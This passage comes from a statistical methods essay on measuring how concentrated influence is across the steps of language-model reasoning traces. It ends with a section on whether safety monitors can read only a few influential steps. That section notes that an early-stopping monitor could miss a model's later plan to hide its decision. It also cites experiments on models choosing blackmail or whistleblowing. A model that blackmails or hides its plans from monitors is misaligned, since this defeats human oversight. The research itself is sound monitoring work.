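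*Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) splits this bias into two parts and shows that the part from estimating entropy is smaller than $k/m$. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives an estimator that, when there are many possible outcomes, does about as well with $n$ samples as the usual formula does with $n \ln n$. When the number of outcomes is small and fixed, the usual formula is already efficient in large samples, so for most mathematics problems extra reruns would probably help more than a different estimator.

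If this bias adds the same amount $c$ to every score, the mean rises from $\mu$ to $\mu + c$ and the Gini coefficient falls to

$$G' = G\,\frac{\mu}{\mu+c}.$$

Suppose 5% of sentences have a true score of 0.5 and the others have no influence. The true Gini coefficient is 0.95 and the mean score is 0.025. A constant offset of 0.06 would lower the coefficient to 0.28. In practice the offset varies randomly from sentence to sentence, which raises the coefficient to about 0.52, still far below the true value.

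When no sentence has any influence, the same bias makes the Gini coefficient too high. Its value then depends on the number of answers, because the noise approximately follows a gamma distribution whose shape depends on that number. A formula that de la Peña and colleagues quote for gamma distributions gives 0.64 for two answers, 0.50 for three and 0.38 for five. Two problems could therefore have different coefficients just because one has a larger number of plausible wrong answers.

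Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, add that KL divergence can rise merely because probability moves between irrelevant answers. They measure how much a step changes the probability of the answer that the original trace reached. This change can be positive or negative, and its errors average out to zero unless you take absolute values.

### Picking the winners and measuring them on the same data

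A top-5% share uses the same scores twice, once to choose the chunks and once to measure them. Chunks reach the top partly because they have real influence and partly because their errors happened to be large. Their measured share is therefore too high on average, even if each score is unbiased.

Du and colleagues tested how much measurement noise matters, using 50 reruns from each step of mathematics solutions by small Qwen3 models. They randomly split the reruns into two halves of 25, picked steps that seemed to have an effect in one half, and remeasured them in the other. When they tested each step on its own, only 10% to 36% of the chosen steps passed again. Their effects shrank to between 0.15 and 0.59 of the original size, and the model with the longest traces had the worst results.

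The test is weak because 50 reruns per position are too few. In the worst case, comparing two such sets can reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more in the probability of an answer. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 reruns per position. By the same calculation, the 100 reruns that Bogdan and colleagues generate, before filtering, would be enough to detect a change of about 0.20.

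Du and colleagues assume that the probability stays level for a while and then jumps, which lets them pool the same reruns across neighbouring positions. A level stretch of 25 steps then provides 1,250 reruns. Of the steps chosen in this way, 97% to 99% passed again in the other half, and their effects kept 93% to 98% of their size.

This method assumes that steps within a level stretch have no effect, which in itself makes influence look concentrated. For Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, only 1.8% of steps in the main test set count as consequential, so a Gini coefficient that set all other steps to zero would be at least 0.98. The method also tends to attribute gradual change to a single step, as it did in 81% of simulations where the probability rose steadily over five steps.

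### Ranking on one half, measuring on the other

An analyst can correct a top-5% share without assuming level stretches:

1. Divide the reruns for each sentence at random into halves A and B.
2. Score the sentences with half A and select the top 5%.
3. Score all the sentences again with half B. From each score, subtract the average score that a null gives for that sentence with the same number of runs.
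4. Keep any negative results, because setting them to zero would bring back the bias.
5. Divide the half-B total of the selected sentences by the half-B total of all sentences.
6. Swap the halves, repeat with other random divisions, and average the shares.

If scores can be positive or negative, the analyst should multiply each half-B score by the sign of the matching half-A score before adding. Errors in half B then cancel because they are unrelated to the signs in half A. If the total in step 5 is not clearly above zero, the analyst should report that the trace has no measurable influence to divide, rather than report a share.

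In an invented example, all 100 chunks of trace 1 have a true influence of 1. In trace 2, five chunks have a true influence of 3 and the other 95 have an influence of 1. Each half of the data gives an estimate of every chunk's influence, with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 1. Since all the true influences are positive, the analyst can add the scores without taking absolute values.

| Share held by the top five chunks | Trace 1 | Trace 2 |
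|---|---|---|
| True share | 5% | 14% |
| Ranked and measured on half A | 15% | 16% |
| Ranked on half A, measured on half B | 5% | 9% |

The traces look almost the same when measured on half A alone, although influence is perfectly even in one of them. Measuring on half B separates them. It gives trace 2 a share of 9%, below the true 14%, because the ranking from half A finds only two or three of the five strong chunks. A reader of this shortlist would get that 9% share. More reruns would improve the ranking and bring the figure closer to 14%.

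The agreement between halves also shows how reliable a ranking is. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which studies how irrelevant text changes models' answers, correlates the results from two halves of its trials and uses the Spearman–Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$, to estimate the reliability of the full set. On one benchmark, the halves correlate at 0.50, which gives a reliability of 0.67. In trace 2, the halves would correlate at only about 0.16, which would give a reliability of about 0.28.

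Each DRTC score is a sum over eight pivots, so an analyst could split the pivots instead of reruns, which DRTC does not have. The analyst would rank chunks by their effects at the odd-numbered pivots and measure their effects at the even-numbered ones. Chang exports the effect of every chunk at every pivot, so this would require no new model runs.

### Choosing what to subtract

Randomly splitting answers into two groups accounts only for sampling error. A model may also react to a change in its text regardless of what the change means. A placebo null, built from changes that should not matter, accounts for this reaction.

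In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show that comparing an edit with a placebo can change the conclusion. Changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, but paraphrasing a sentence, the placebo, changed it in 14.1%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. They then reanalysed an earlier study of medical prompts, with paraphrases that altered about as many tokens as the original edits. Only 5 of 120 tests found an effect larger than the placebo's. The same approach did detect gender bias when the task was to predict people's occupations from biographies, so it doesn't erase every effect.

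Bogdan and colleagues may already be able to use the paraphrased reruns that their filter discards as a placebo test. Comparing the answers from those reruns with the answers from the original sentence would show how much the score changes when the meaning stays nearly the same. Some sentences would have too few paraphrases for this comparison, but the most paraphrases would be available for predictable sentences, which have the fewest replacements that pass the filter.

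The average null score should be subtracted from each sentence's score before the concentration statistic is computed. This removes the offset, although the random part of the error remains. In the earlier example with five answers, subtracting the null Gini coefficient (0.38) from the measured one (0.52) instead gives 0.14, far below the true value of 0.95.

*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026), a paper on DNA sequences, argues against the continued practice of reporting how well attribution scores perform relative to an implicit baseline of zero. It subtracts the level expected by chance to set the starting point, then uses separate shuffled controls to judge whether a result is significant. For a reasoning trace, the average of the null distribution sets the starting point, and its spread shows how large a value chance could produce.

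The null is an estimate too. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model has trained on benchmark questions, computed its placebo baseline from several random divisions of the data. The baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null. The paper recommends using at least eight divisions and a wider margin of error to allow for uncertainty in the baseline.

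### Uncertainty within a trace and across traces

Chang gives 95% confidence intervals for the medians over 24 problems. The intervals for the Gini coefficient are 0.479 to 0.557 for LFM2.5-1.2B, 0.491 to 0.549 for Phi-4-Mini, 0.519 to 0.625 for Ministral-3-3B and 0.556 to 0.670 for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. All four exclude the Gaussian benchmark of 0.414, but the first two include the exponential benchmark of 0.5. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the interval for the top-5% share is 26.4% to 33.6%. The larger run's 20.9% is well below that, so random variation in which 24 traces were chosen is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

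Chang computed these intervals by repeatedly drawing 24 traces at random from the original 24, with replacement. They show how much the median might change with other problems of the same kind, but leave out any error in each trace's own value. To estimate that error, the analyst has to separately redraw the reruns for each sentence or vary the settings. Redrawing noisy reruns adds more noise, so the redrawn Gini coefficients will tend to be biased too. Redrawing the chunks would be a mistake, because they are the whole trace and not a sample from it.

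Averaging over many traces doesn't remove the bias from noise. If the influence scores in 500 long traces were pure Gaussian noise, their average Gini coefficient would be about 0.41, with a very narrow confidence interval. Averaging repeated measurements of each chunk does help, provided the analyst averages the signed values before taking the absolute value. The mean of four independent measurements has half the error of one.

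The result also depends on whether researchers average the coefficients or pool the data. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), which simulates communities of AI agents choosing papers to read, reports the mean of five communities' Gini coefficients instead of the coefficient of their pooled choices. If each community concentrated on a different paper, the mean would be high, but the pooled coefficient would be lower. Pooling reasoning traces can instead raise the coefficient, because chunks from traces with strong influence would dominate those from traces with hardly any.

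A mean or median can also hide traces that have no influential step. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. In 58% of the responses, at least one step clearly changed the probability of the model's final answer. That share fell to 15% when they added a sentence saying that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. The drop occurred because the model's answer was usually fixed before the reasoning began. A Gini coefficient computed for the other 85% of responses would mostly reflect noise.

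## Statistics that hold up, and how to report them

A Gini coefficient doesn't show how long a trace is, whether its scores cancel out, or how much of the unevenness is noise. The five measurements below provide this information. They are recommendations derived from the axioms, not an established standard, and some other choices would satisfy the same axioms.

### The procedure

Each chunk $i$ has an influence share $p_i$, computed from absolute scores, and a length share $w_i$, the fraction of the trace's tokens it contains. The analyst also keeps the signs of the scores.

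1. Divide each $p_i$ by $w_i$ to get the chunk's influence density, and sort the chunks from densest to least dense. Plot the running total of influence against the running total of text. On this coverage curve, find how much of the text it takes to reach 80%, 90% and 95% of the influence. These are the reading fractions.
2. Compute the effective fraction,
$$E = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{w_i}\Bigr).$$
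3. Multiply $E$ by the number of tokens in the trace to get the effective length.
4. If the scores have signs, compute the cancellation ratio and note whether the net total is positive or negative.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on scores from a noise null.

The coverage curve is the length-weighted Lorenz curve read from the other end. Straight lines join its points, which assumes that influence is spread evenly within each chunk. Someone who can read only whole chunks may need more text than the curve indicates, and the densest chunks aren't always the best choice. For example, suppose one chunk holds 10% of the influence in 5% of the text, and another holds 80% in half of the text. A reader who wants 80% needs only the second chunk, although the first is denser.

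The sum in step 2 is the Theil index, $T$, measured relative to length. For chunks of equal length, it is the usual $\ln N - H$. When every stretch of text has influence in proportion to its length, $T$ is 0 and the effective fraction, $E$, is 1. If all the influence is spread evenly over a tenth of the text, $E$ is 0.1. Any trace with an effective fraction of 0.1 has the same Theil index as that case.

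Ecologists use the inverse of this quantity to compare communities. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity: The Axiomatic Approach*, calls it relative diversity and interprets it as how unusual one community is compared with another. For example, geckos are common in Portugal and rare in Russia, so Portugal's reptiles are unusual compared with Russia's. Here the text is the reference community, and a trace is unusual when its influence is in places that make up little of the text.

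Dividing the effective number of chunks for influence shares by the effective number for length shares can miss concentration. Roberto (2015), in *The Divergence Index*, shows why. If a university's students are 75% women and its engineering students are 25% women, both groups have the same three-to-one mix, so comparing their diversity finds no segregation. Similarly, if one chunk has 75% of the text and 25% of the influence, and a second has the reverse, the two effective numbers are equal and their ratio is 1, as if influence were spread evenly over the text. The effective fraction, which compares the shares chunk by chunk, is 0.58.

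Roberto lets the analyst choose the reference distribution. For a human reader, $w_i$ could be each chunk's share of reading time instead of its share of tokens.

### The six scores again

The six chunks from Chang's polynomial example have a nominal length of 16 tokens each, or 96 in total. Adding them in descending order of density brings the running total of influence to 43.7%, 75.7%, 86.5%, 93.5%, 99.3% and 100%. Reaching 80% takes the first two chunks and 40% of the third, which is 2.4 of the six chunks, or 39.9% of the text.

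The Theil index is 0.440, so $E = e^{-0.440} = 0.644$. This equals 3.86 effective chunks divided by six. The effective length is 61.8 tokens.

| Measurement | Six scores | Two copies | Six zeros added | Chunks 4 and 5 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the trace | 96 | 192 | 192 | 96 |
| Reading fraction, 80% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 20.0% | 48.2% |
| Reading fraction, 90% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 29.2% | 61.3% |
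| Reading fraction, 95% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 35.5% | 71.0% |
| Effective fraction | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.322 | 0.747 |
| Effective length, in tokens | 61.8 | 123.6 | 61.8 | 71.7 |
| Cancellation ratio | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The cloned and padded traces are equally long, but the cloned one has twice the effective length because its extra text has influence. Merging chunks 4 and 5 hides that nearly all of their combined influence is in chunk 4. A reader aiming for 80% of the influence then has to read more of the weak text in chunk 5. The 95% reading fraction doesn't change, since a reader needs both chunks to reach 95% anyway.

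### Proofs

Let the trace have $M$ tokens, so that its effective length is $EM$.

**Cloning.** With $r$ copies of the trace, each $p_i$ becomes $r$ shares of $p_i/r$, and each $w_i$ becomes $r$ shares of $w_i/r$. The densities don't change, so

$$\sum_i r\cdot\frac{p_i}{r}\,\ln\frac{p_i/r}{w_i/r} = T.$$

$E$ therefore stays the same. The trace now has $rM$ tokens, which multiplies the effective length by $r$.

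**Padding.** Add $m$ tokens without influence, and let $a = M/(M+m)$ be the fraction of the new trace that is original text. The influence shares stay the same, but each original $w_i$ shrinks to $a w_i$. The filler adds nothing to the sum, so

$$T' = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{a w_i} = T - \ln a, \qquad E' = aE.$$

The effective length is $aE(M+m) = EM$, as before.

**Splitting a chunk of even density.** If one piece gets a fraction $t$ of the chunk's text, it also gets a fraction $t$ of its influence. Both pieces keep the old density, and their terms add up to

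$$t\,p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{w_i} + (1-t)\,p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{w_i} = p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{w_i}.$$

Neither $E$ nor the effective length changes.

**Merging.** Let chunks $a$ and $b$ have a combined influence share $P = p_a + p_b$ and a combined length share $W = w_a + w_b$. If $P$ is positive, merging them lowers the Theil index by

$$T - T' = P\left[\frac{p_a}{P}\ln\frac{p_a/P}{w_a/W} + \frac{p_b}{P}\ln\frac{p_b/P}{w_b/W}\right].$$

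The bracket is a KL divergence that compares how the two chunks divide their influence with how they divide their text. It is never negative, so merging the chunks can only raise $E$ and the effective length or leave them unchanged. They stay unchanged only if the two densities are equal or neither chunk has influence. For chunks 4 and 5, the formula gives 0.148, which equals the drop in the Theil index from 0.440 to 0.292 after the merger. As with the length-weighted Gini coefficient, the proof assumes that influence is additive.

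The merging formula is a case of the chain rule, which Leinster explains with two dialects of French. If someone encodes Swiss French with a code designed for Canadian French, the extra code length per symbol is the extra length for the letters plus the extra length for the accents. Merging chunks is like dropping the accents, which leaves only the extra length for the letters.

The reading fractions have matching properties. Cloning leaves the coverage curve unchanged, and padding squeezes it to the left by the factor $a$. Merging replaces part of the curve with a straight line that lies on or below it, so reaching any given level of influence takes at least as much text as before.

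### Breaking the result down by group

The chain rule also lets an analyst divide a trace's concentration between kinds of text, such as planning and calculation. If group $g$ has a share $P_g$ of the influence and its own Theil index $T_g$, then

$$T = T_{\text{between}} + \sum_g P_g T_g.$$

The between-group index treats each group as one large chunk. If the first three chunks in the six-score example form one group and the last three form another, the between-group index is 0.008 of the total 0.440, so about 98% of the measured concentration is within the groups.

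The group weights have to be influence shares. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026) shows that if analysts weight the groups by population instead, the remainder that should represent differences between groups can be negative, or zero even when the group averages differ. An analyst who weights the parts of a trace by length could therefore conclude that planning and calculation are equally dense in influence when they aren't.

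### The same values for noise

No null scores exist for Chang's six chunks, so exponential noise has to stand in for them. It has the advantage that the averages have exact formulas. If $N$ equally long chunks have independent exponential scores, the $k$-th largest influence share averages

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=k}^{N}\frac{1}{j},$$

and the Theil index averages $\ln N - \sum_{j=2}^{N} 1/j$. For six chunks that is $1.792 - 1.450 = 0.342$. The reading fractions in the table come from the average noise curve, the effective fraction comes from the average Theil index, and the cancellation ratio assumes that each sign is equally likely.

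| Measurement | Six scores | Exponential noise |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top chunk | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| Reading fraction, 80% | 39.9% | 49.1% |
| Reading fraction, 90% | 58.4% | 64.9% |
| Reading fraction, 95% | 71.0% | 77.3% |
| Effective fraction | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Effective length, in tokens | 61.8 | 68.2 |
| Cancellation ratio | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The Theil index of the noise has a standard deviation of 0.175. The measured index of 0.440 is only about half a standard deviation above the noise average, so these six scores are not convincingly more concentrated than noise. The signs are a little more informative, because random signs would produce a cancellation ratio of 0.13 or less about one time in ten.

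In a long trace, the reading fractions at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels are 44%, 59% and 70% for exponential noise, and 50%, 65% and 75% for the absolute values of Gaussian noise. A reader therefore learns very little from the fact that half of a trace holds 80% of its influence.

Chang doesn't report reading fractions, but the published statistics limit them. If a trace has equally long chunks and the median values from the run of 500 MATH problems (a Gini coefficient of 0.586 and a top-5% share of 20.9%), its coverage curve passes through 20.9% at 5% of the text, never gets steeper, and has an area of $(1 + 0.586)/2 = 0.793$ beneath it. Any such curve reaches 80% of the influence between 22% and 41% of the text, or roughly 600 to 1,100 tokens in a trace of the median length, 2,694 tokens.

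Pure exponential noise has an 80% reading fraction of 44%, just outside this range. But Gaussian noise with 29% of the chunks set to zero nearly matches Chang's two medians and has a fraction of 36%, within it, so the range can't rule out noise. Anyone with Chang's exported scores could calculate the exact fractions.

### Where these measurements fall short

A reading fraction can stay the same after a transfer of influence. If 0.4 of the strongest chunk's score moves to the second strongest of the six chunks, the two become almost equal. The reading fractions at 80%, 90% and 95% stay the same because a reader at any of those levels already needs both chunks. The effective fraction rises from 0.644 to 0.650, as the transfer principle requires. The three levels are also arbitrary, which is a reason to publish the whole curve.

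The effective fraction responds to every transfer, but it is harder to interpret. The economist Amartya Sen called the Theil index an arbitrary formula without much intuitive sense. *The Census and the Second Law* (2017), which applies the index to seats in the US House of Representatives, explains it by imagining that someone draws a dollar of income at random and asks whose it is. The uncertainty of the answer is the entropy, and the Theil index is how far that entropy falls below its maximum. The paper loosely describes the index as the uncertainty itself.

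Taking the exponential turns the index into a fraction, but that fraction doesn't determine how much influence the same share of the text holds. In the six-score example, the densest 64% of the text holds 92% of the influence. If 99 of 100 equally long chunks score 1 and the other scores 50, the effective fraction is 0.40, but the densest 40% of the text holds only 60% of the influence. Only the coverage curve shows how much influence a given amount of reading would cover.

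If the 50 in the same trace is an error and the true score is 1, influence is perfectly even and the effective fraction should be 1. The error lowers the effective fraction to 0.40, but it lowers the 80% reading fraction only from 80% to 70%.

The split-sample correction can be used on the coverage curve but not on the effective fraction. It leaves some scores negative, and the formula for the effective fraction takes the logarithm of each share, which is undefined for negative shares. It is better to report the uncorrected effective fraction beside its value under the null.

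None of these measurements depends on the total amount of influence, so the mean absolute score still has to accompany them.

### Alternatives that pass the same tests

The proofs above don't single out the effective fraction. One minus the length-weighted Gini coefficient also stays the same under cloning, shrinks in proportion under padding, and can only rise under merging. So does a length-weighted version of the inverse Herfindahl index,

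$$E_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2/w_i}.$$

When chunks are equally long, $E_2$ is the inverse Herfindahl index divided by $N$. Inoua proposes this ratio as a measure of equality and describes it as the fraction of dominant elements. The unweighted inverse Herfindahl index responds wrongly when chunks are merged. Merging chunks 4 and 5 lowers it from 3.19 to 2.67 but raises $E_2$ from 0.53 to 0.68.

The alternatives differ in how strongly they respond to the largest scores.

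| Measurement | Chang's six scores | 100 equal chunks, one raised to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the length-weighted Gini | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Effective fraction, $E$ | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Length-weighted inverse Herfindahl, $E_2$ | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Reading fraction, 80% | 40% | 70% |

The trace with the raised score is more concentrated than the other by $E$ and $E_2$, but less concentrated by the Gini coefficient and the reading fraction. One of its chunks holds a third of the influence, and the rest is divided equally among the others.

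$E_2$ is risky when scores contain errors because it depends heavily on the largest score. The Gini coefficient is safer, but it doesn't break down exactly into concentration within and between groups. The effective fraction is a compromise between the two, though an analyst who never needs the breakdown could reasonably use the length-weighted Gini coefficient instead.

Another option is to plot a whole family of effective fractions, with a parameter $q$ that sets how much the densest chunks count:

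$$E_q = \Bigl(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\, w_i^{\,1-q}\Bigr)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

At $q=0$, if we count only chunks with some influence, this is the fraction of the text that has any. As $q$ approaches 1 it becomes $E$, and at $q=2$ it is $E_2$. Ecologists plot the corresponding curves for species. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) explains that one community is unambiguously more diverse than another when its curve is higher throughout, and that when the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much importance we give rare species.

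### Counting near-duplicates once

Models often repeat themselves, and every measurement so far treats a repeated step as a separate one. In 2012, Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a family of diversity measures that takes similarity into account. The analyst gives each pair of chunks a similarity $Z_{ij}$ between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (identical). At $q=1$, the effective number of distinct chunks is

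$$D^Z = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln \sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j\Bigr).$$

Leinster and Meckes call the inner sum a species' ordinariness. Here it is a chunk's average similarity to any chunk, itself included, drawn at random in proportion to influence. If no two chunks have anything in common, the inner sum is $p_i$ and the formula gives the usual $e^H$.

Suppose ten steps have equal influence, and five of them restate the same calculation. The ordinary effective number is 10. If those five have a similarity of 1 to each other and every other pair of steps has a similarity of 0, $D^Z$ is 4.5. The trace contains six distinct ideas, but $D^Z$ is below 6 because one of them has half the influence.

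The method also offers another way to handle the choice of where to divide a trace into steps. Leinster describes a community of three species with shares of 10%, 30% and 60%, in which biologists reclassify the last species as two equally common ones. If the formula treats the two new species as entirely different, the effective number at $q=1$ rises from 2.45 to 3.72. With a similarity of 0.9 between them, it rises only to 2.53. An analyst who splits a long step in two could likewise assign the halves a high similarity.

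The similarities are hard to choose. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, so a program would have to score them. Bogdan and colleagues already compare sentences by meaning to filter their reruns, and the same technique could score the pairs. But "the answer is 19" and "the answer is 20" are nearly identical as text, and a monitor must not treat them as one step. *How to partition diversity* (2014) makes the opposite point about ecosystems, where unrelated species can play similar roles. Likewise, two steps that share few words may serve the same purpose in an argument.

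Similarity can't recover influence that the scoring method missed, so two copies of a step that both score zero drop out of the formula. The result counts distinct steps rather than the amount of text, so it can supplement the effective length but not replace it. It would be most useful to a reader who can recognise and skip repeated steps.

### When the ordinary Gini coefficient is enough

Hurley and Rickard's recommendation of the Gini coefficient still holds for many comparisons of traces. The ordinary coefficient is enough to rank traces when one method produced all the scores, the chunks are equally long, the traces have similar lengths and noise levels, and their Lorenz curves don't cross. It is also a quick way to check whether a change of settings has altered the results.

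The Gini coefficient alone isn't enough to estimate how much text to read, or to compare models that write different amounts of filler. Chang's median coefficients are 0.499 for LFM2.5-1.2B and 0.584 for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Adding filler to a trace with the first value would raise it to the second if the filler made up 17% of the new length. The effective length would stay the same, because the influential text would not have changed.

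### Reporting checklist

- Describe the scoring method, what a score of zero means, and any clipping or rescaling.
- State how the trace was cut, and give the number of chunks and tokens.
- Plot the coverage curve and give the reading fractions at 80%, 90% and 95%.
- Give the effective fraction and the effective length.
- Give the mean absolute score. For signed scores, add the cancellation ratio and the sign of the net total.
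- Put the value under a noise null beside every measurement, and explain how the null was made.
- Score the trace again with at least one other chunk size.
- Calculate everything for each trace separately, then give the median, the spread, and the number of traces with no measurable influence.

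## Does concentrated influence let a monitor read only a few steps?

A low reading fraction means that a small part of a trace holds most of its influence. It doesn't follow that a monitor can skip the rest. That conclusion needs four more premises:

1. Finding the influential steps costs less than reading the whole trace.
2. Different ways of scoring influence pick largely the same steps.
3. The highest-scoring steps are enough, taken together, to follow how the model reached its answer.
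4. The evidence of an error or of misconduct is in those steps.

A trace could have a correctly measured Gini coefficient of 0.95 and still fail any of these conditions.

### Finding the steps from the text

The simplest approach is to have a language model read the trace and mark the steps that matter. But two steps can look alike and differ greatly in influence. Du and colleagues describe a geometry problem where two sentences in a model's trace raise the possibility of an earlier mistake. The first, "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", does not change the probability of the model's final answer. The second, which is about the coordinates of point A, raises that probability from about 52% to 94%, because the model then finds a sign error.

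Du and colleagues asked four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to rate the steps of mathematics solutions written by a small Qwen3 model. They compared the ratings with labels based on reruns, in which about 2% of the steps were consequential. The best judge ranked these steps better than chance, but its score was one-ninth of the ceiling on the main test set and one-sixth on a second set. The ceiling is the score from using half of the reruns to predict labels made from the other half, so noise in the labels doesn't explain the gap.

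Du and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models to predict each step's effect. This helped, but the results depended heavily on whether the solution was right. The table gives the precision of the top 0.5% of steps, meaning the fraction of them that were truly consequential.

| Test set | Final answer | Precision | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Incorrect | 0.55–0.60 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Main | Correct | 0.08–0.16 | 0.72 |
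| Second | Incorrect | 0.55–0.72 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Second | Correct | 0.18–0.29 | 0.56 |

Even with high precision, such a short list leaves most of the consequential steps unread. If 2% of all steps are consequential, a list of 0.5% can include at most a quarter of them. It includes 15% of them at a precision of 0.60 and 4% at 0.16. Longer lists are less precise. For incorrect answers, precision drops to about half the ceiling when the list grows to 2% of the steps.

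Even the good results for incorrect answers may look better than they are. Du and colleagues point out that the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to recognise. A monitor would read the answer anyway. It also couldn't identify the wrong answers in advance, so it couldn't determine when the list was reliable.

Nikankin and colleagues found a similar weakness in a much stronger judge. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge equal numbers of important and removable steps, so guessing would be right half the time. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, even when it could see the preceding reasoning.

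### Finding the steps from the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these numbers whether a step was important. The probe was at least 80% accurate on the same kind of balanced test. Accuracy fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when the model processed each step without the problem and the earlier reasoning, so a step's importance depends partly on what came before it.

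*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also trained probes using importance scores from resampling. It reports that the probes identify important sentences reliably and take many orders of magnitude less compute than the hundreds of reruns per prompt that they replace, and it suggests using them for real-time monitoring. Nikankin and colleagues' results make this plausible, because their probe uses only activations from the current step and earlier ones, so it can run before the trace is finished.

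A probe that is 80% accurate on a balanced test can still produce a shortlist of mostly unimportant steps when important ones are rare. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 80% of important steps and 80% of unimportant ones. If 20 of a trace's 100 steps are important, it would flag 16 of them and 16 unimportant ones. If only two are important, it would still flag about 20 unimportant ones. Real traces may also be harder to classify than the test, because Nikankin and colleagues did not label steps that seemed influential at first but turned out to be removable.

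*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* argues that importance scores probably reflect real properties of the model's computation, because a probe can predict them from the model's activations. But a probe can also learn to predict an artefact. In DRTC, for example, chunks close to a pivot tend to score higher, so a probe could learn to recognise text near likely pivots without learning anything else about influence.

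The extra computation a probe needs depends on who is monitoring. A model's developer already computes the activations while the model writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. An outside auditor may have only the text. Nikankin and colleagues found that a probe on one model's activations predicts the importance of another model's steps about as well, so the auditor could pass the trace through an open model. The open model would still have to process every token.

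Let $f$ be the selector's cost per token as a fraction of the monitor's, and let $b$ be the fraction of the trace that the monitor reads. The total cost is $(f + b)$ times the cost of a full reading by the monitor. If $f = 0.1$ and $b = 0.1$, the auditor saves 80%. If the selector costs as much per token as the monitor, $f = 1$, and selecting and reading a shortlist costs more than having the monitor read the whole trace.

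A simpler way to read less is to stop at one point in the trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) estimated the model's answer at the end of each step. The answer often settled within a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps left its probability unchanged. Probes could locate this point, and stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with a negligible loss of performance. A monitor that stopped there would save as much reading, and would read continuous text instead of scattered excerpts. But it would miss anything the model wrote afterwards, such as a plan to hide what it had decided to do.

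### Do the methods pick the same steps?

Chang compared DRTC's ranking of chunks with those of four other methods on the 24 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A gradient method measures how sensitive the model's output is to small changes in each chunk. Smooth masking searches for the gradual mask over the text that most changes the output, occlusion removes one chunk at a time, and activation patching replaces a chunk's internal activations. All values are medians.

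| Method | Overlap of top 10 | Overlap of top 5 | Rank correlation with DRTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Smooth masking | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Occlusion | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Activation patching | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.04 |

The overlaps suggest much closer agreement than the correlations do. They are consistent with dividing the number of shared chunks by the number on either list. If that is the formula, activation patching and DRTC typically share three of their top five chunks and eight of their top ten, even though their rankings are almost unrelated.

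Whether that overlap is impressive depends on how many chunks Chang compared. Two random lists of ten from a trace of 168 chunks would share fewer than one chunk on average. But if the comparison covered only 12 chunks, any two lists of ten would share at least eight. Chang doesn't give an overlap for random lists, which would show whether the reported overlap is more than chance would produce.

Bogdan and colleagues compared their own methods. Sentences that receive more attention from receiver heads tend to have a larger effect on later sentences in the reruns, but the correlation is only 0.22. Their attention-blocking scores correlate with the rerun scores at 0.20 across all sentence pairs, and at 0.34 for those fewer than five sentences apart. They consider these correlations substantial because the methods measure partly different things and the rerun scores are noisy.

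For a shortlist, though, a correlation of 0.22 is very low. If the scores follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, a sentence in one method's top 5% has about a 12% chance of being in the other's, compared with 5% if the scores were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.53, the chance is about 27%. A cautious monitor could read both lists, but at a correlation of 0.22 the two lists together would cover 9.4% of the sentences, nearly twice as many as one list.

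Noise explains some of the disagreement. The correlation between two noisy measures is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both of Bogdan and colleagues' measures had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.22 would mean a true correlation of 0.44. More reruns would then raise the observed correlation, but the two methods would still produce quite different lists.

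Measured influence also depends on the type of intervention. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) tried to discourage models from blackmail or whistleblowing by inserting sentences into their reasoning. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other traces had little effect on the final decision. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point in its own reasoning had larger effects, and for some targets eliminated the behaviour. Methods that edit the text artificially could therefore underestimate influence.

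The evidence for this is weaker in the text the model wrote immediately afterwards. In the blackmail scenario, the model's own sentences changed its plan in 67.4% of cases, compared with 64.7% for handwritten ones.

Results can also vary within one method. When Chang blocked only some of a model's attention heads, the rank correlation with the standard version fell as low as 0.22. Still, DRTC's top-ranked chunks did better than random ones in another test, where Chang slightly altered either the top-ranked chunk or a random one from the same part of the trace. In 74% of the 19 traces with stable results, altering the top chunk lowered the probability of the correct answer more. A monitor that read DRTC's top chunks would probably do better than one that read random chunks, but it couldn't treat the remaining chunks as unimportant.

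### Are the top steps enough together?

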